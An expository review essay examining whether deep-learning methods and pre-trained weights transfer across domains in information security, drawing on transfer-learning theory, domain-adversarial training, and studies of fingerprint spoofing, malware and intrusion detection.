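# Domain independence in deep learning and its value for information security

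## What domain independence means and why it matters in security

Deep learning is a branch of machine learning in which a network of many layers learns from examples how to turn an input, such as a photograph, into a prediction. Information security is the protection of information and computer systems from unauthorized access, use, disclosure, change or destruction. In the second half of the 2010s, researchers began to use deep networks widely to recognize malicious programs, spot intrusions in network traffic and tell living fingers from silicone copies. They often adapted a network that had already worked on photographs, speech or translation instead of designing one for the purpose.

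Domain independence is the idea that a deep-learning method's success depends on the type of data, not the field the data come from. In *Deep Learning in Information Security*, a survey of 77 papers, Thaler, Menkovski and Petkovic (2018) called it one of the most crucial advantages of deep learning. They wrote that if the methods solve problems on a data type in one domain, "they most likely will also ...". They hoped for exchange even between fields as far apart as health care and security.

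Domain independence is an appealing but ambiguous idea. It could mean that a network's design carries over to a new field, or that an already trained network does. Understanding what a network learns helps explain why these differ.

### From raw input to representation

Before deep learning, a program that sorted inputs into classes needed an expert to choose the measurements, called features, that it would use. *Open-Source Framework for Encrypted Internet and Malicious Traffic Classification* (Bader, Lichy and colleagues, 2022) gathers many features that specialists have devised for network traffic, such as the smallest, largest and average packet sizes in a connection, the share of small packets, and the number of digits in a requested domain name. A simple classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold, so all the insight comes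 from the choice of features.

A classifier that computes a weighted sum of its inputs needs a step between it and the raw data that responds to what matters and ignores the rest. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) illustrate this in a review for *Nature* using the Samoyed, a white wolf-like dog breed. Two photographs of a Samoyed can differ in almost every pixel if the pose and background differ, while a Samoyed and a white wolf in the same pose can look nearly identical. A weighted sum of pixels cannot group the first pair together while separating the second.

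In a deep network, the layers before the final one turn the input into a list of numbers called the representation. Each layer takes a list of numbers *x* from the layer below and computes *y* = σ(*Wx* + *b*), where *W* and *b* hold the layer's adjustable numbers, called weights, and σ is a simple non-linear function, often one that replaces negative values with zero. In an image network, the first layer typically responds to edges, the second to small arrangements of edges and the third to parts of objects. The final layer turns the representation into a score for each class.

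A deep network learns its intermediate features through training, without a person specifying them. The weights start at random values. The training program feeds in a few labelled examples, measures the error, and calculates for every weight whether a small increase would raise or lower that error. It then adjusts each weight in the direction that reduces the error and repeats the process with more examples. Nothing in this procedure is specific to dogs or malware, which is the basis for calling deep learning domain independent.

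The architecture, or arrangement of layers, is less neutral. A convolutional network slides the same small filter across its whole input. As LeCun and colleagues explain, this suits data in which neighbouring values tend to be correlated and a pattern can appear anywhere, such as sound and language in one dimension, images in two and video in three. A recurrent network updates an internal state as it moves along a sequence, which suits data whose order matters. These are assumptions about the form of the data, not its subject, so it makes sense that Thaler and colleagues tied success to data type.

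*DeepMAL* (2020) describes a detector of malicious traffic that was meant to learn from the incoming bytes with no expert involvement. Its input is every byte of a packet as a number, with long packets cut to a fixed length and short ones padded with zeros. But the network addresses were deleted first because they could bias the result, and foreseeing that problem required knowledge of networks. If most of the malicious traffic in a dataset comes from a few infected machines, their addresses predict the label but don't help detect attacks anywhere else.

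### Domains, tasks and shortcuts

*A Survey on Transfer Learning* (Pan and Yang) gives the standard definitions of a domain and a task, and *Transfer Learning for Security* (Li, Kundu and colleagues, 2024) adopts them for security. A domain, 𝒟 = {𝒳, *P*(*X*)}, consists of the space of possible inputs, 𝒳, and the probability of each input, *P*(*X*). A task, 𝒯 = {𝒴, *f*(·)}, consists of the set of labels, 𝒴, and the unknown rule that assigns them, *f*(·), which can also be written as the conditional probability *P*(*Y*|*X*). When software sorts documents, for example, 𝒳 might be every possible list of the words present in a document, *P*(*X*) how common each list is, and 𝒴 the labels true and false. The source domain supplies the training data, and the target domain is where the model has to work.

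Two domains can differ in their input space or in the probabilities of the inputs. Documents in two languages have different input spaces, while documents in one language on two topics share an input space but not its probabilities. Similarly, a hospital and a video service may log the same fields for every connection but produce very different traffic. The task may also differ. A large upload at two in the morning could be the nightly backup at one company and a theft at another.

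Thaler and colleagues use "domain" more loosely than Pan and Yang, to mean a whole field such as health care. In Pan and Yang's sense, moving a model from one company's network to another can change its domain even though the field stays the same.

Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. It can occur even when the location stays the same. Pan and Yang describe systems that estimate a user's indoor position from Wi-Fi signal strengths. These strengths vary over time and between devices, so a model that fits data from one month or phone may do worse on data from another.

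Researchers usually test a model by shuffling one dataset, training on part of it and testing on the rest. Both parts then come from the same distribution, so the test doesn't reveal whether the model depends on that distribution. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout but could only guess when the positions changed, because it had learned location instead of shape. The paper calls such a rule a shortcut, meaning one that performs well on test data like the training data but fails on data that differ systematically.

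Their less artificial example is a network that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognize the hospital, partly from a metal token visible on the scans, and this helped it predict pneumonia because the disease was more common at some hospitals. A random split could not have exposed the problem, since the tokens appeared in both the training and test sets. Security datasets contain many similar cues, and the addresses that the *DeepMAL* researchers deleted are only the easiest to notice.

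### Five data types, and how easily one becomes another

Thaler and colleagues sort the security literature by the form of the input data, so that researchers in other fields can look up what worked on data of a similar form.

| Data type | Form | Security example |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | Values with positions in a grid | Telling real fingerprint images from fakes |
| Sequential | An ordered list of events | Finding where functions begin and end in a program's bytes |
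| Structured | Records with fixed fields, or semi-structured data such as graphs | Detecting intrusions from records of network traffic |
| Text | Characters or words | Finding anomalies in system logs |
| Multi-modal | Two or more forms together | Detecting bullying from Instagram pictures and comments |

The boundaries between these forms of data are not sharp, as Thaler and colleagues acknowledge. An image can be treated as a sequence of patches. In one study they describe, researchers turned a program's control flow, the map of which instruction can follow which, into a coloured picture and used an image network to look for malware. In another, a network modelled on an image recognizer identified speakers from pictures of their voices, and got 63.5% of utterances right among 101 people. Even the log example in the table is doubtful as text, because the researchers first converted each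 line into an event number and then worked with the sequence of numbers. Thaler and colleagues classify each study by the form of data that finally reaches the network.

A single network flow, meaning the packets two machines exchange in one connection, can be represented as all five data types. The framework of Bader and colleagues can summarize a flow as a record of statistics or pass on its first bytes, commonly 784, as a sequence. Since 784 is 28 times 28, the same bytes can also form a small square greyscale image. The FlowPic format instead uses a histogram of packet sizes and arrival times as the image. Other researchers have treated flows as a language and applied text methods to them, and some detectors combine several of these representations.

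This weakens the claim. If almost anything can become an image, then the "same data type" condition is easy to meet and cannot be what makes a method work. Convolutional networks do well on photographs because neighbouring pixels are related. In the folded picture, byte 1 sits directly above byte 29, but nothing about the traffic relates them. The data have the format of an image but lack the regularities that the architecture was built to exploit. The network may still do well, since neighbouring bytes in each row are also adjacent in the traffic, but the success of such networks on photographs is weak evidence that it will.

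### Reusing a method and reusing weights

Method reuse means taking an architecture and training procedure from one field and training the network from scratch on data from another. Weight reuse means taking the trained parameters themselves.

Weight reuse usually begins with pre-training, in which developers train a network on a large general dataset, often without human labels. One of the two main ways to use the resulting network is fine-tuning, which means training it further on the target task. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Domain-Generalizable Face Anti-Spoofing* (2026) fine-tunes a version of DINOv2, a network pre-trained on unlabelled images, to tell real faces from photographs or videos of faces. The new final layer learns ten times as fast as the pre-trained part, so that the old weights change only slightly.

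The other option is to freeze the encoder's pre-trained weights and train only a small classifier on top. This is a good test of what the representation already holds, and the results can vary a great deal. In *A Systematic Failure Analysis of Vision Foundation Models* (2026), a study of fake irises, frozen DINOv2 had an error rate of about 7% on one held-out dataset and 50%, no better than chance, on another.

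The 2018 survey mostly supports the reuse of methods rather than trained models. It refers to successful methods and to solutions that researchers can reuse, and it describes the application of deep learning as "data dependent, but not domain dependent". It lists transfer learning, described as training on a large body of unrelated data and then fine-tuning on a small labelled set, separately among the research directions that might ease the shortage of labels. This suggests that the survey's main claim does not cover transfer learning.

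Still, the survey is easy to misread as saying that trained weights carry over between domains, because its conclusion says that "models and methods" do, and in everyday usage a model includes its weights. Some of the studies it reviews took a design that had worked on handwritten digits and trained it to read CAPTCHAs, the distorted characters that websites use to keep out bots. Others started from networks with weights trained on photos. The survey's tables list both kinds only by architecture name.

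Work on fake fingerprints shows the difference between reusing a network's weights and reusing a method. LivDet 2015 was a competition to separate images of live fingers from images of copies in materials such as gelatine, latex and wood glue. The winners, Nogueira and colleagues, reused the weights of a network pre-trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and fine-tuned them on fingerprints. The network reached an average accuracy of 95.51%. In *Fingerprint Spoof Buster*, Chugh, Cao and Jain (2017) took MobileNet, an architecture for sorting photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet categories, replaced its 1,000 outputs with two and trained it from scratch on the competition's data. It reached 99.03%.

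The photo-trained weights may not explain the winners' higher error, because the two systems also used different networks and, more importantly, different inputs. The winners shrank each whole image to a small square, which lost detail. Chugh and colleagues cut out patches around the minutiae, the points where a ridge ends or forks, and turned each patch to a common orientation. When they used a similar number of patches from random places, the average error fell by 33%. With patches at the minutiae it fell by 78%, from the winners' 4.49% to 0.97%. If both figures start from the winners' error, more than half of the gain came from knowing where on a finger to look, which is the kind of expert knowledge that learned features were supposed to make unnecessary.

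The patches also solved a shortage of training data. Public fingerprint collections are too small to train a convolutional network, according to *Deep Learning based Fingerprint Presentation Attack Detection* (2023), a survey of the field. Taking about 48 patches from each print turns the 2,000 training images from a typical reader into about 96,000.

A fair comparison would train one network twice on the same patches, once from photo-trained weights and once from random ones. Nogueira and colleagues included a network with random weights in their study, but according to the 2023 survey, it used only random, untrained filters. Beating that network shows that photo-trained weights are better than random ones, but not that they are better than training from scratch.

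Chugh and colleagues ran another test that more clearly separates whether a method works on different data from whether its trained weights transfer. On the 2011 competition data, their network had an average error of 1.24% when it was trained and tested on images from one make of fingerprint reader, Biometrika, and 2.45% on another, ItalData. When they trained on Biometrika and tested on ItalData, the error was 25.35%, and the reverse gave 25.21%. On the 2013 data, switching readers raised the error less, from 0.3% or below to about 4%. So the method worked on both readers, but on the 2011 data the weights trained on either one performed poorly on the other, even though the data type, task and field were the same.

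Evidence for one kind of reuse is therefore not evidence for the other. When a model does well after retraining, this shows that the training procedure can find good weights from labelled examples of the target, but not whether weights trained elsewhere would have helped. Similarly, a model's weights may perform very poorly on an unfamiliar network or device, but that is no reason to expect the same design to fail after training on local data.

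### What security would gain

Thaler and colleagues describe expert features as labour-intensive to make, often brittle and specific to one problem. Skilled people are also in short supply. Meister, Akram and Markantonakis (2018), in *Deep Learning Application in Security and Privacy*, cite a forecast that by 2019 the field would lack up to a quarter of the trained professionals it needed. They saw deep learning as a way to manage with less specialist knowledge, but warned that it would not solve every problem.

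The claim that expert features are brittle is open to some doubt. Thaler and colleagues themselves report a study by Czajka that compared expert and learned features for detecting attacks with rotated biometric images. The learned features did better when training and test images came from the same sensor, but the expert features did better when the sensor changed. A feature that a person chose for a reason can still work when the data changes in a way that breaks a pattern the network happened to find.

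A general method is also useful because security teams work with programs, packets, logs, emails, images and radio signals, and it is hard to sustain a separate line of research for each. If a method's success depends on the type of data rather than the field it comes from, a team with an unusual sequence of device signals could start with methods that work on speech.

Examples of attacks are scarce, and someone has to examine each sample to label it as malicious or not. Li and colleagues consider the shortage of good data, and the drift of data over time, at least as serious in security as in other fields. New families of malware keep appearing, often with few specimens, and nobody wants to collect and label a large dataset for each one. Li and colleagues hope that a model with knowledge from a richer source domain will need only a handful of examples from the target domain.

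These benefits come from different kinds of reuse. Method reuse saves design work because a team can start from a proven architecture instead of inventing features. It doesn't reduce the need for labels, because the network still has to learn everything from the team's own data. Only weight reuse can do that. Li and colleagues stress this need most, but the 2018 survey gives the least support to the claim that weights can be reused. Weight reuse can also hurt performance. Pan and Yang call it negative transfer when knowledge from a poorly related source makes performance on the target worse. In deep learning, this means that a pre-trained model performs worse than one that started from random weights. Knowing the data type is not enough to determine how closely source and target must be related to avoid this.

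## What learning theory says about transfer

Learning theory is the mathematical study of when a model that fits its training examples will also be right about new ones. It partly answers how closely source and target must be related, and the answer differs for method reuse and weight reuse.

### What an architecture assumes

In method reuse, the training and test data can come from the same distribution. If they do, a model's error on new examples differs from its error on the training examples by at most roughly √(*v*/*m*). Here *m* is the number of training examples, and *v*, the VC dimension, is the largest number of inputs that models of the chosen kind can label in every possible way. The formula is the same for photographs and packets, so a more flexible model needs more examples in any field.

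An architecture helps by reducing flexibility in a way that suits the data. A layer that connects each of the 784 pixels in a 28 × 28 image to each of 784 outputs has 614,656 weights. A convolutional layer that slides one 5 × 5 filter across the same image has 25. This reduction relies on the assumption that nearby pixels are related and patterns can appear anywhere. A recurrent network similarly needs fewer weights for sequences because it applies the same ones at every step.

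The network needs fewer examples if these assumptions fit the data, but if they don't, the architecture may exclude the rules that would have worked. Suppose someone applies the same shuffle to the pixels of every photograph in a dataset. A fully connected network can learn just as well as before, because its design doesn't depend on which pixels are neighbours, but a convolutional network loses most of its advantage, even though the data still have the form of an image. Folding packet bytes into a square causes a milder form of the same problem.

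So theory supports the claim that a method should transfer to new data that have the regularities its architecture assumes, which is weaker than the claim Thaler and colleagues made.

### Which layers carry over

Reusing weights requires more than a suitable architecture, because the weights reflect what the network learned from the source data. In networks trained on photographs, the first layer nearly always learns to detect edges and blobs of colour, whatever the dataset and with or without labels. The last layer's class scores are useless for other classes, so the features must change from general to specific somewhere in between.

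Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, measured where this happens. They randomly divided the 1,000 ImageNet categories into two sets of 500, A and B, with about 645,000 images each, and trained an eight-layer convolutional network on each set. For every *n* from 1 to 7, they then copied the first *n* layers of the A network into a new network, froze them, and trained the remaining layers on B from random weights. If the new network performed as well as one trained entirely on B, the copied features were general enough for B.

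As a control, they also copied the lower layers of B's own network, froze them, and retrained the rest on B. These features suited B, but accuracy still fell when the cut was in the middle of the network, especially after layers 4 and 5. Neighbouring layers had adjusted to each other during the original training, and the new upper layers could not relearn that adjustment with the lower ones frozen. Without this control, the whole loss would have seemed to come from A's features being too specific.

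Layers 1 and 2 transferred from A to B with almost no loss of accuracy. Copying layer 3 as well reduced accuracy slightly, and copying layers 4 to 7 reduced it further. At layers 3 to 5, most of the loss came from separating layers that had adjusted to each other during training. At layers 6 and 7, most of it came from features that were specific to A. With seven layers copied, accuracy was 8 percentage points below that of the network trained on B. When Yosinski and colleagues instead put 551 categories of man-made things in one set and 449 natural ones in the other, the loss was 25 points. Both sets still consisted of ImageNet photographs, so the larger loss came from the tasks being less closely related, not from a change in data type.

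Freezing the weights is a harsh test of transfer. When the researchers let the copied layers keep learning on B, the loss in the random split disappeared, and accuracy averaged 1.6% higher than for the network trained only on B. Control networks given the same extra training time did not improve in this way, so the gain came from training on A. The gain was small, but B already had hundreds of thousands of labelled examples, and few security datasets have that many.

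The general-to-specific pattern may not be limited to images. *Neural Networks Trained to Solve Differential Equations Learn General Representations* (2018) found general features in networks that solve equations too, as its title indicates. But features can be general within a family of problems and useless outside it. Edge detectors work on photographs because objects have outlines. An image made from packet bytes contains no objects, so there is no theoretical reason to expect its edges to mean anything. Experiments are needed to show whether weights trained on photographs help with such images.

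### A bound on error in a new domain

The hardest case of weight reuse is a model that goes to work in the target domain without any labels from it. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, introduce it with a spam filter that a company has trained on its current users' email and wants to adapt for a new user. They proved a limit on how badly such a model can do:

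ε_T(*h*) ≤ ε_S(*h*) + ½*d*(S, T) + λ

The model is *h*, and ε_S(*h*) and ε_T(*h*) are the shares of source and target inputs it gets wrong. The full theorem adds a term for the uncertainty of estimating *d* from a limited sample, and this term shrinks as the number of unlabelled inputs grows.

The divergence, *d*(S, T), measures how different the two domains are for the kind of model in use. Any two models of that kind disagree with each other on some fraction of source inputs and some fraction of target inputs. The divergence is twice the largest gap between these fractions that any pair can produce, so it lies between 0 and 2. A difference between the domains that affects no such model's output does not add to the divergence.

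The joint error, λ, is the lowest sum of source error and target error that any single model of this kind can achieve. It is large if the domains give different labels to the same input. Suppose that identical-looking night-time uploads make up 4% of the connections at each of two companies, but are backups at one and thefts at the other. Every model then gets these connections wrong at one company or the other, so λ is at least 4%, however much data there is.

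The proof uses the best joint model, *h*\*. The model *h* can be wrong on the target only where *h*\* is wrong or the two disagree. They disagree on the target at most ½*d* more often than on the source, where they can disagree only if at least one of them is wrong. The target error of *h* is therefore at most its source error, plus ½*d*, plus the source and target errors of *h*\*, whose sum is λ.

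An analyst can estimate the divergence without task labels. The analyst marks every source input 0 and every target input 1, trains a classifier to tell them apart, and measures its error, *e*, on held-out inputs. With equal numbers from each domain, the estimate is 2(1 − 2*e*). This is 0 if the classifier can't tell the domains apart and is wrong half the time, and 2 if it is always right.

In an invented example, an intrusion detector has a source error of 2% and λ is 1%. If the domain classifier has an error of 45%, half the divergence is 1 − 2 × 0.45 = 10%, and the bound on target error is 2 + 10 + 1 = 13%. If the domain classifier has an error of 10%, half the divergence is 80% and the bound is 83%. The second bound guarantees almost nothing, since tossing a coin would be wrong only half the time.

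A bound of 83% is only an upper limit, and the detector's actual error could still be 2%. The domain classifier might distinguish the two networks by a feature that this detector doesn't use, such as typical packet size. The divergence would still reflect that difference, because it covers everything that a model of this kind could use, even though the difference wouldn't affect this detector's target error.

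The 13% is also less reliable than it looks. Ben-David and colleagues point out that the estimate from a domain classifier is only a lower limit on the divergence that the theorem needs. A better classifier might separate the domains more easily, and finding the best one is computationally intractable even for linear models. Measuring λ requires labels from the target, and a team with enough labels to measure it accurately would not need to adapt a source model. The researchers assumed that λ was negligible in their own experiments, which classified Amazon reviews as positive or negative. That assumption is reasonable for reviews, because praise for a book and praise for a frying pan use many of the same words, but it is harder to justify for network traffic.

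The experiments used clothing reviews as the target and reviews of other products as sources. For books and DVDs, the estimated distance alone was well above one half, so the bound was useless for predicting the error rate. The distance was more useful for comparing sources, since more distant ones did lead to more errors on clothing. A security team could use it to choose among source datasets before paying anyone to label local data.

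The theory also covers training on a mixture of source and target examples. Once there are more than about *v*/*A*² labelled target examples, where *A* is the total distance between the domains, no amount of source data can improve the guarantee. With values close to those in the review experiments, the threshold was about 3,130. This result is about mixing datasets and should not be applied to pre-trained weights. Yosinski and colleagues' networks had far more target labels than that and still benefited from pre-training, though the task was different and the models were much larger.

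### Training a network to ignore the domain

The divergence depends on the representation that the classifier receives, so learning a representation in which the domains look alike can reduce it. *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues), an earlier version of the theory, suggested this strategy. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015) built it into the network's training.

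Their design has three parts. A feature extractor turns the input into a representation, a label predictor uses the representation to predict the class, and a domain discriminator uses it to guess whether the input came from the source or the target. Each round of training works as follows:

1. The training program takes a batch of examples, half of them labelled source examples and half unlabelled target examples, and passes them through the feature extractor.
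2. The label predictor classifies the source examples. The program adjusts both the label predictor and the feature extractor to reduce the errors.
3. The discriminator guesses the domain of every example. The program adjusts the discriminator to guess better.
4. The program adjusts the feature extractor so that the discriminator guesses worse.

The feature extractor therefore minimizes *L*_label − *wL*_domain, where the two *L*s are the losses (measures of error) of the label predictor and the discriminator, and *w* is the weight given to the second. The discriminator minimizes *L*_domain, so it and the extractor have opposing objectives. One extra layer between them implements this by reversing the sign of the correction passed back from the discriminator. Ganin and colleagues raised *w* gradually from 0 to 1 because the discriminator's signal is mostly noise early in training. After training,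 only the extractor and label predictor are needed.

If this works, even a good discriminator ends up close to 50% error and the estimated divergence is close to zero. The researchers tested it on pictures of digits and traffic signs, with no target labels in training:

| Source | Target | Accuracy without adaptation | With adversarial training | Trained on target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | The same digits blended into colour photos | 52.3% | 76.7% | 96.0% |
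| Computer-generated numbers | Photographed house numbers | 86.7% | 91.1% | 92.2% |
| Photographed house numbers | Handwritten digits | 54.9% | 73.9% | 99.4% |
| Computer-generated traffic signs | Photographed traffic signs | 79.0% | 88.7% | 99.8% |

These are large gains for a method that needs no new labels, but three of the four results are still more than ten points below those of a network trained on the target. In a fifth test, going from handwritten digits to house numbers, the method did not improve on the unadapted network's accuracy of about 25%. Adaptation had worked in the reverse direction, probably because house numbers are more varied. This suggests starting from the more varied domain when there is a choice.

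Domain-adversarial training lies somewhere between method reuse and weight reuse. It transfers the information in the source labels, but the resulting weights suit one pair of domains, so a new target needs its own data and another round of training. Li and colleagues describe a version for intrusion detection in which the label predictor separates attacks from benign traffic. How well such systems perform on unfamiliar networks is a separate question.

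### When matching the domains backfires

Transfer can succeed without making the domains look alike. Ganin and colleagues examined features from an autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct its input, on Amazon reviews. These features helped a classifier move between products, although they made the products easier to tell apart. This is consistent with the theory, which gives only an upper bound on error, so the error can be low even when the divergence is high.

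Matching the domains perfectly does not guarantee transfer either. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example where perfect matching ruins a solvable problem. Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and those above −½ are positive. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and those below 1½ are positive. The rule "positive between −½ and 1½" classifies both domains correctly. Suppose a representation adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input. Both domains are then spread evenly between 0 and 1, so no discriminator can separate them. But the upper half is positive in the source, while the lower half is positive in the target. Whatever a model predicts for a given number is right in one domain and wrong in the other, so its two error rates add up to 100%.

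Matching reduced the bound's divergence term to zero but raised λ from 0 to 1. The drop in divergence is easy to see during training, but the rise in λ can't be detected without target labels. A model with no errors on the source would be wrong on every target example.

This example depends on an unlucky choice of representation. A different problem arises whenever the domains have different proportions of each label. Suppose that half of 1,000 source connections are attacks, but only 100 of 1,000 target connections are. If the representations match perfectly, any classifier that uses them must flag the same share of connections in both domains. A classifier that makes no errors on the source flags 500 connections there, so it also flags 500 on the target. At most 100 of these can be attacks, which leaves at least 400 false alarms and a target error of at least 40%. A detector trained without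 target data might have done much better.

Zhao and colleagues proved a general version that also covers imperfect matching:

ε_S + ε_T ≥ ½(*D*_labels − *D*_representations)²

Each *D* is a distance between the source and target distributions (the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 to 1), and the result applies when the label distributions are at least as far apart as the representation distributions. For the proportions in the example, the bound gives a minimum total error of about 7%, compared with 40% from simple counting. The researchers acknowledge that their bound is not the tightest possible, but it shows that no algorithm of this kind can avoid the trade-off. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) concludes that algorithms that only match representations and minimize source error are "fundamentally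 flawed" when label proportions differ.

The experimental evidence is less clear. Zhao and colleagues trained domain-adversarial networks on three digit collections with different proportions of each digit. Target accuracy rose quickly, in fewer than ten iterations, then slowly fell while source accuracy kept improving. This fits their theorem, but ordinary overfitting to the source could produce the same curve. Ganin and colleagues had seen a similar slight decline in their own tests on photos of office objects, and it became much worse when they switched the discriminator off, so in that case matching was limiting the decline.

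The natural remedy is to account for label proportions, for instance by weighting the source examples so that their mix of labels resembles the target's. This requires estimating how common attacks are in the target. Security datasets often contain a large share of attacks because researchers want enough examples to learn from, while attacks on a live network may be a tiny fraction of the traffic. The mismatch is therefore likely to be large for live networks, where the true proportion is hardest to know.

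### Where security strains the assumptions

The bound limits the total error rate, which is a poor measure of a detector when attacks are rare. If one connection in 1,000 is an attack, a detector that never raises an alarm has an error rate of 0.1%. A detector could therefore miss every attack and still meet even the best bound in the earlier example, 3% with a divergence of zero.

The theory also treats the target distribution as fixed, but an attacker can respond to the model. A malware author can test variants against a detector until one gets through and then distribute only that variant, which moves the malicious part of the distribution to where the detector is wrong. The domain classifier can barely detect this shift when attacks are rare. If attacks are one connection in 1,000 and every attacker changes tactics while normal traffic stays the same, at most 0.1% of the distribution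 has moved. The best possible domain classifier would still be wrong at least 49.95% of the time, and the estimated divergence would be almost zero. The detector could go from catching every attack to catching none without violating the theorem. How quickly detectors decay in practice has to be measured.

New kinds of attack are a further difficulty because domain adaptation assumes that the task stays the same while the inputs change. Li and colleagues note that a target network may contain attack types that the source does not. A model that classifies attacks by type has no output for a new one. If the model only separates attacks from benign traffic, it has a suitable label, but its source examples may not show that the new behaviour is an attack. Domain-adversarial training could make this worse. A new attack that appears only in the target helps the discriminator recognize the target,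 so the feature extractor is trained to make the attack resemble source traffic, quite possibly normal traffic.

Anomaly detection, which learns what normal activity looks like and flags departures from it, may not avoid the problem. *Outside the Closed World*, a 2010 paper on intrusion detection by Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson, criticizes this approach, arguing that machine learning is much better at finding more of what it has already seen than at finding something new and meaningful. Network traffic varies so much, even within one organization, that harmless oddities are common, so an operator who receives an alert still has to work out what the oddity means. That depends partly on local policy, since heavy file sharing may be acceptable at a university and forbidden at a bank.

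Sommer and Paxson's argument implies that an anomaly detector that learned normal traffic on one network acts as a domain classifier when its weights are reused on another. It flags whatever differs from the first network, so the more the domains differ, the more false alarms it raises. Errors also do more harm here than in many other uses of machine learning. A bad film recommendation does almost none, but each false alarm takes an analyst's time and a missed intrusion can be very damaging. For intrusion detection, Sommer and Paxson recommended giving machine learning a narrow task and understanding what the system's results mean, rather than abandoning it or taking a general method and hoping that it fits.

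Attackers can't easily change everything about an attack, which is a good reply to the most pessimistic version of these arguments. Ransomware has to make files unreadable, and a program that steals data has to send it somewhere. If a detector relies on properties that an attack needs to work, the attacker has to give up part of the attack or find another way to carry it out to evade detection. Such properties are also good candidates for transfer, because they should be present on any network where the same attack occurs.

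*Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (2017) tested this idea on malicious PDF files. It calls a feature conserved if an attacker can't change it on its own without breaking the malicious function. A common defence is to train a detector against a simulated attacker who alters the features directly. This defence worked against attacks that could be carried out with real malware when the detector examined the files' content, but it had limited effect when the detector examined their structure. Including conserved features in the simulation significantly improved the results for both kinds of detector.

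This evidence is encouraging, but it comes from one file format, and harmless software can share the conserved properties of an attack. Backup software, for example, also encrypts files and sends large amounts of data elsewhere. Which properties are conserved also depends on the format and the attacker's goal, so someone has to identify them again for each kind of attack. This loses some of the savings in expert effort that made domain independence attractive.

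## What reviews of the literature have found

Learning theory sets limits on transfer, but only experiments can show how often transfer works in security. Thaler and colleagues based their claim of domain independence on a systematic search for such experiments, so the strength of the claim depends partly on which studies they found.

### How the 2018 survey chose its papers

Thaler and colleagues searched leading journals and conferences in security, data mining and artificial intelligence for work published between January 2007 and 8 May 2018. They found 177 candidates and kept 77 after excluding workshop papers, posters, proposals without experiments, and papers that gave too little detail or had no explicit security goal. Eleven of the 77 study the security of deep learning itself, such as whether a model leaks its training data, so only the other 66 are relevant to the claim.

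Of the 77 papers in the survey, 64 appeared after 2016, so the field was very young. More than a third were about biometrics, most of the tasks involved images or audio, and 46 were classification tasks. The survey's tables list only one malware detector and two network intrusion detectors, compared with 37 entries for image data.

These entries support the idea that methods can be reused across domains. Of the 29 image classifiers, nine use AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet competition, or a variant of it. Four use VGG, a deeper network for photographs, and four use LeNet-5, which had worked well on handwritten digits. Researchers trained these networks to recognize people by their walk, identify fake leather under a microscope and detect defaced websites.

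Some tasks needed large changes to the design. Ye and colleagues built a network to detect messages hidden in images. Networks that recognize objects also take images as input, but they should ignore tiny changes to pixels, and a hidden message consists of exactly such changes. The team therefore started the first layer with filters that suppress the picture's content. They also used the average value in each small region, where networks commonly keep only the largest.

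Thaler and colleagues found it hard to say which architectures suit which tasks. Several architectures often worked on the same task, and good results often came from preparing the data in a particular way or adding more of it. When a network borrowed from another domain performs well, its architecture may therefore have contributed little to the result.

### Why published successes cannot establish transfer

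A survey of published work mostly finds attempts that succeeded. *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026), a survey of methods for finding software flaws, warns of this bias in the literature it covers. Suppose 20 teams adapt an image network to security data, and only the five with good results publish. A survey would find five successes and no failures, even though the method failed three times out of four. The claim that a method will "most likely" succeed on similar data is a claim about its success rate, which nobody can estimate without knowing about the failures.

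Most of the studies also trained and tested their networks on data from the same source. Czajka's comparison, in which expert features beat learned ones on an unfamiliar sensor, was an exception. Same-source tests can support reusing a method, but not reusing trained weights. Shortcuts in a dataset can weaken even the evidence for reusing the method.

The evidence for domain independence is also strongest where the claim is least surprising. Neural networks built for photographs work well on photographs of faces, but this is weak evidence of how well they would work on network packets, which are a different kind of data.

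Thaler and colleagues also had reservations. Deep learning does best on loosely structured data such as pixels and sound, while security data often consist of fields whose meanings are already known, such as the date column of a log. Good labels take a lot of work, errors have serious consequences, and attackers change their behaviour. In their conclusion, Thaler and colleagues wrote that methods from elsewhere can "readily be applied" to some well-defined problems, such as matching biometrics and breaking CAPTCHAs. This claim is much easier to defend than the general one in their abstract.

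### Reviews of other security tasks

*Using Deep Learning to Solve Computer Security Challenges* (Choi, Liu and colleagues, 2019) reviewed eight problems, including several that the 2018 survey barely covered. It examined program analysis, malware classification, network attacks, anomalies in system logs and two defences against attacks that hijack the order in which a program runs its instructions. It also examined memory forensics, which searches a copy of a computer's memory for traces of an attack, and fuzzing, which feeds a program many altered inputs to expose flaws.

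Choi and colleagues thought deep learning could be a "game changer" because it needs less feature design and less expert knowledge. But over 93% of the papers they reviewed converted the raw data before giving it to the network, and they wrote that this preparation depends heavily on knowledge of security. Fuzzing was the main exception, since any byte of an input file might matter.

One of Choi and colleagues' own experiments supports method reuse. DeepLog, which detects anomalies in logs, learns to predict the next event and raises an alarm when the actual event is not among the events it ranked most likely. It gives each of 29 event types an arbitrary code. Choi and colleagues replaced the codes with word embeddings, a language-processing technique that gives words similar lists of numbers if they appear in similar contexts. Missed anomalies fell from 705 to 219, and false alarms from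 711 to 680, but the test used logs from a single file system.

The fuzzing studies all trained a separate model for each program. Choi and colleagues inferred from this that what a model learns from one program can't be applied to another, but training separate models doesn't show that a shared one would fail. They asked future researchers to find out whether some knowledge holds across programs.

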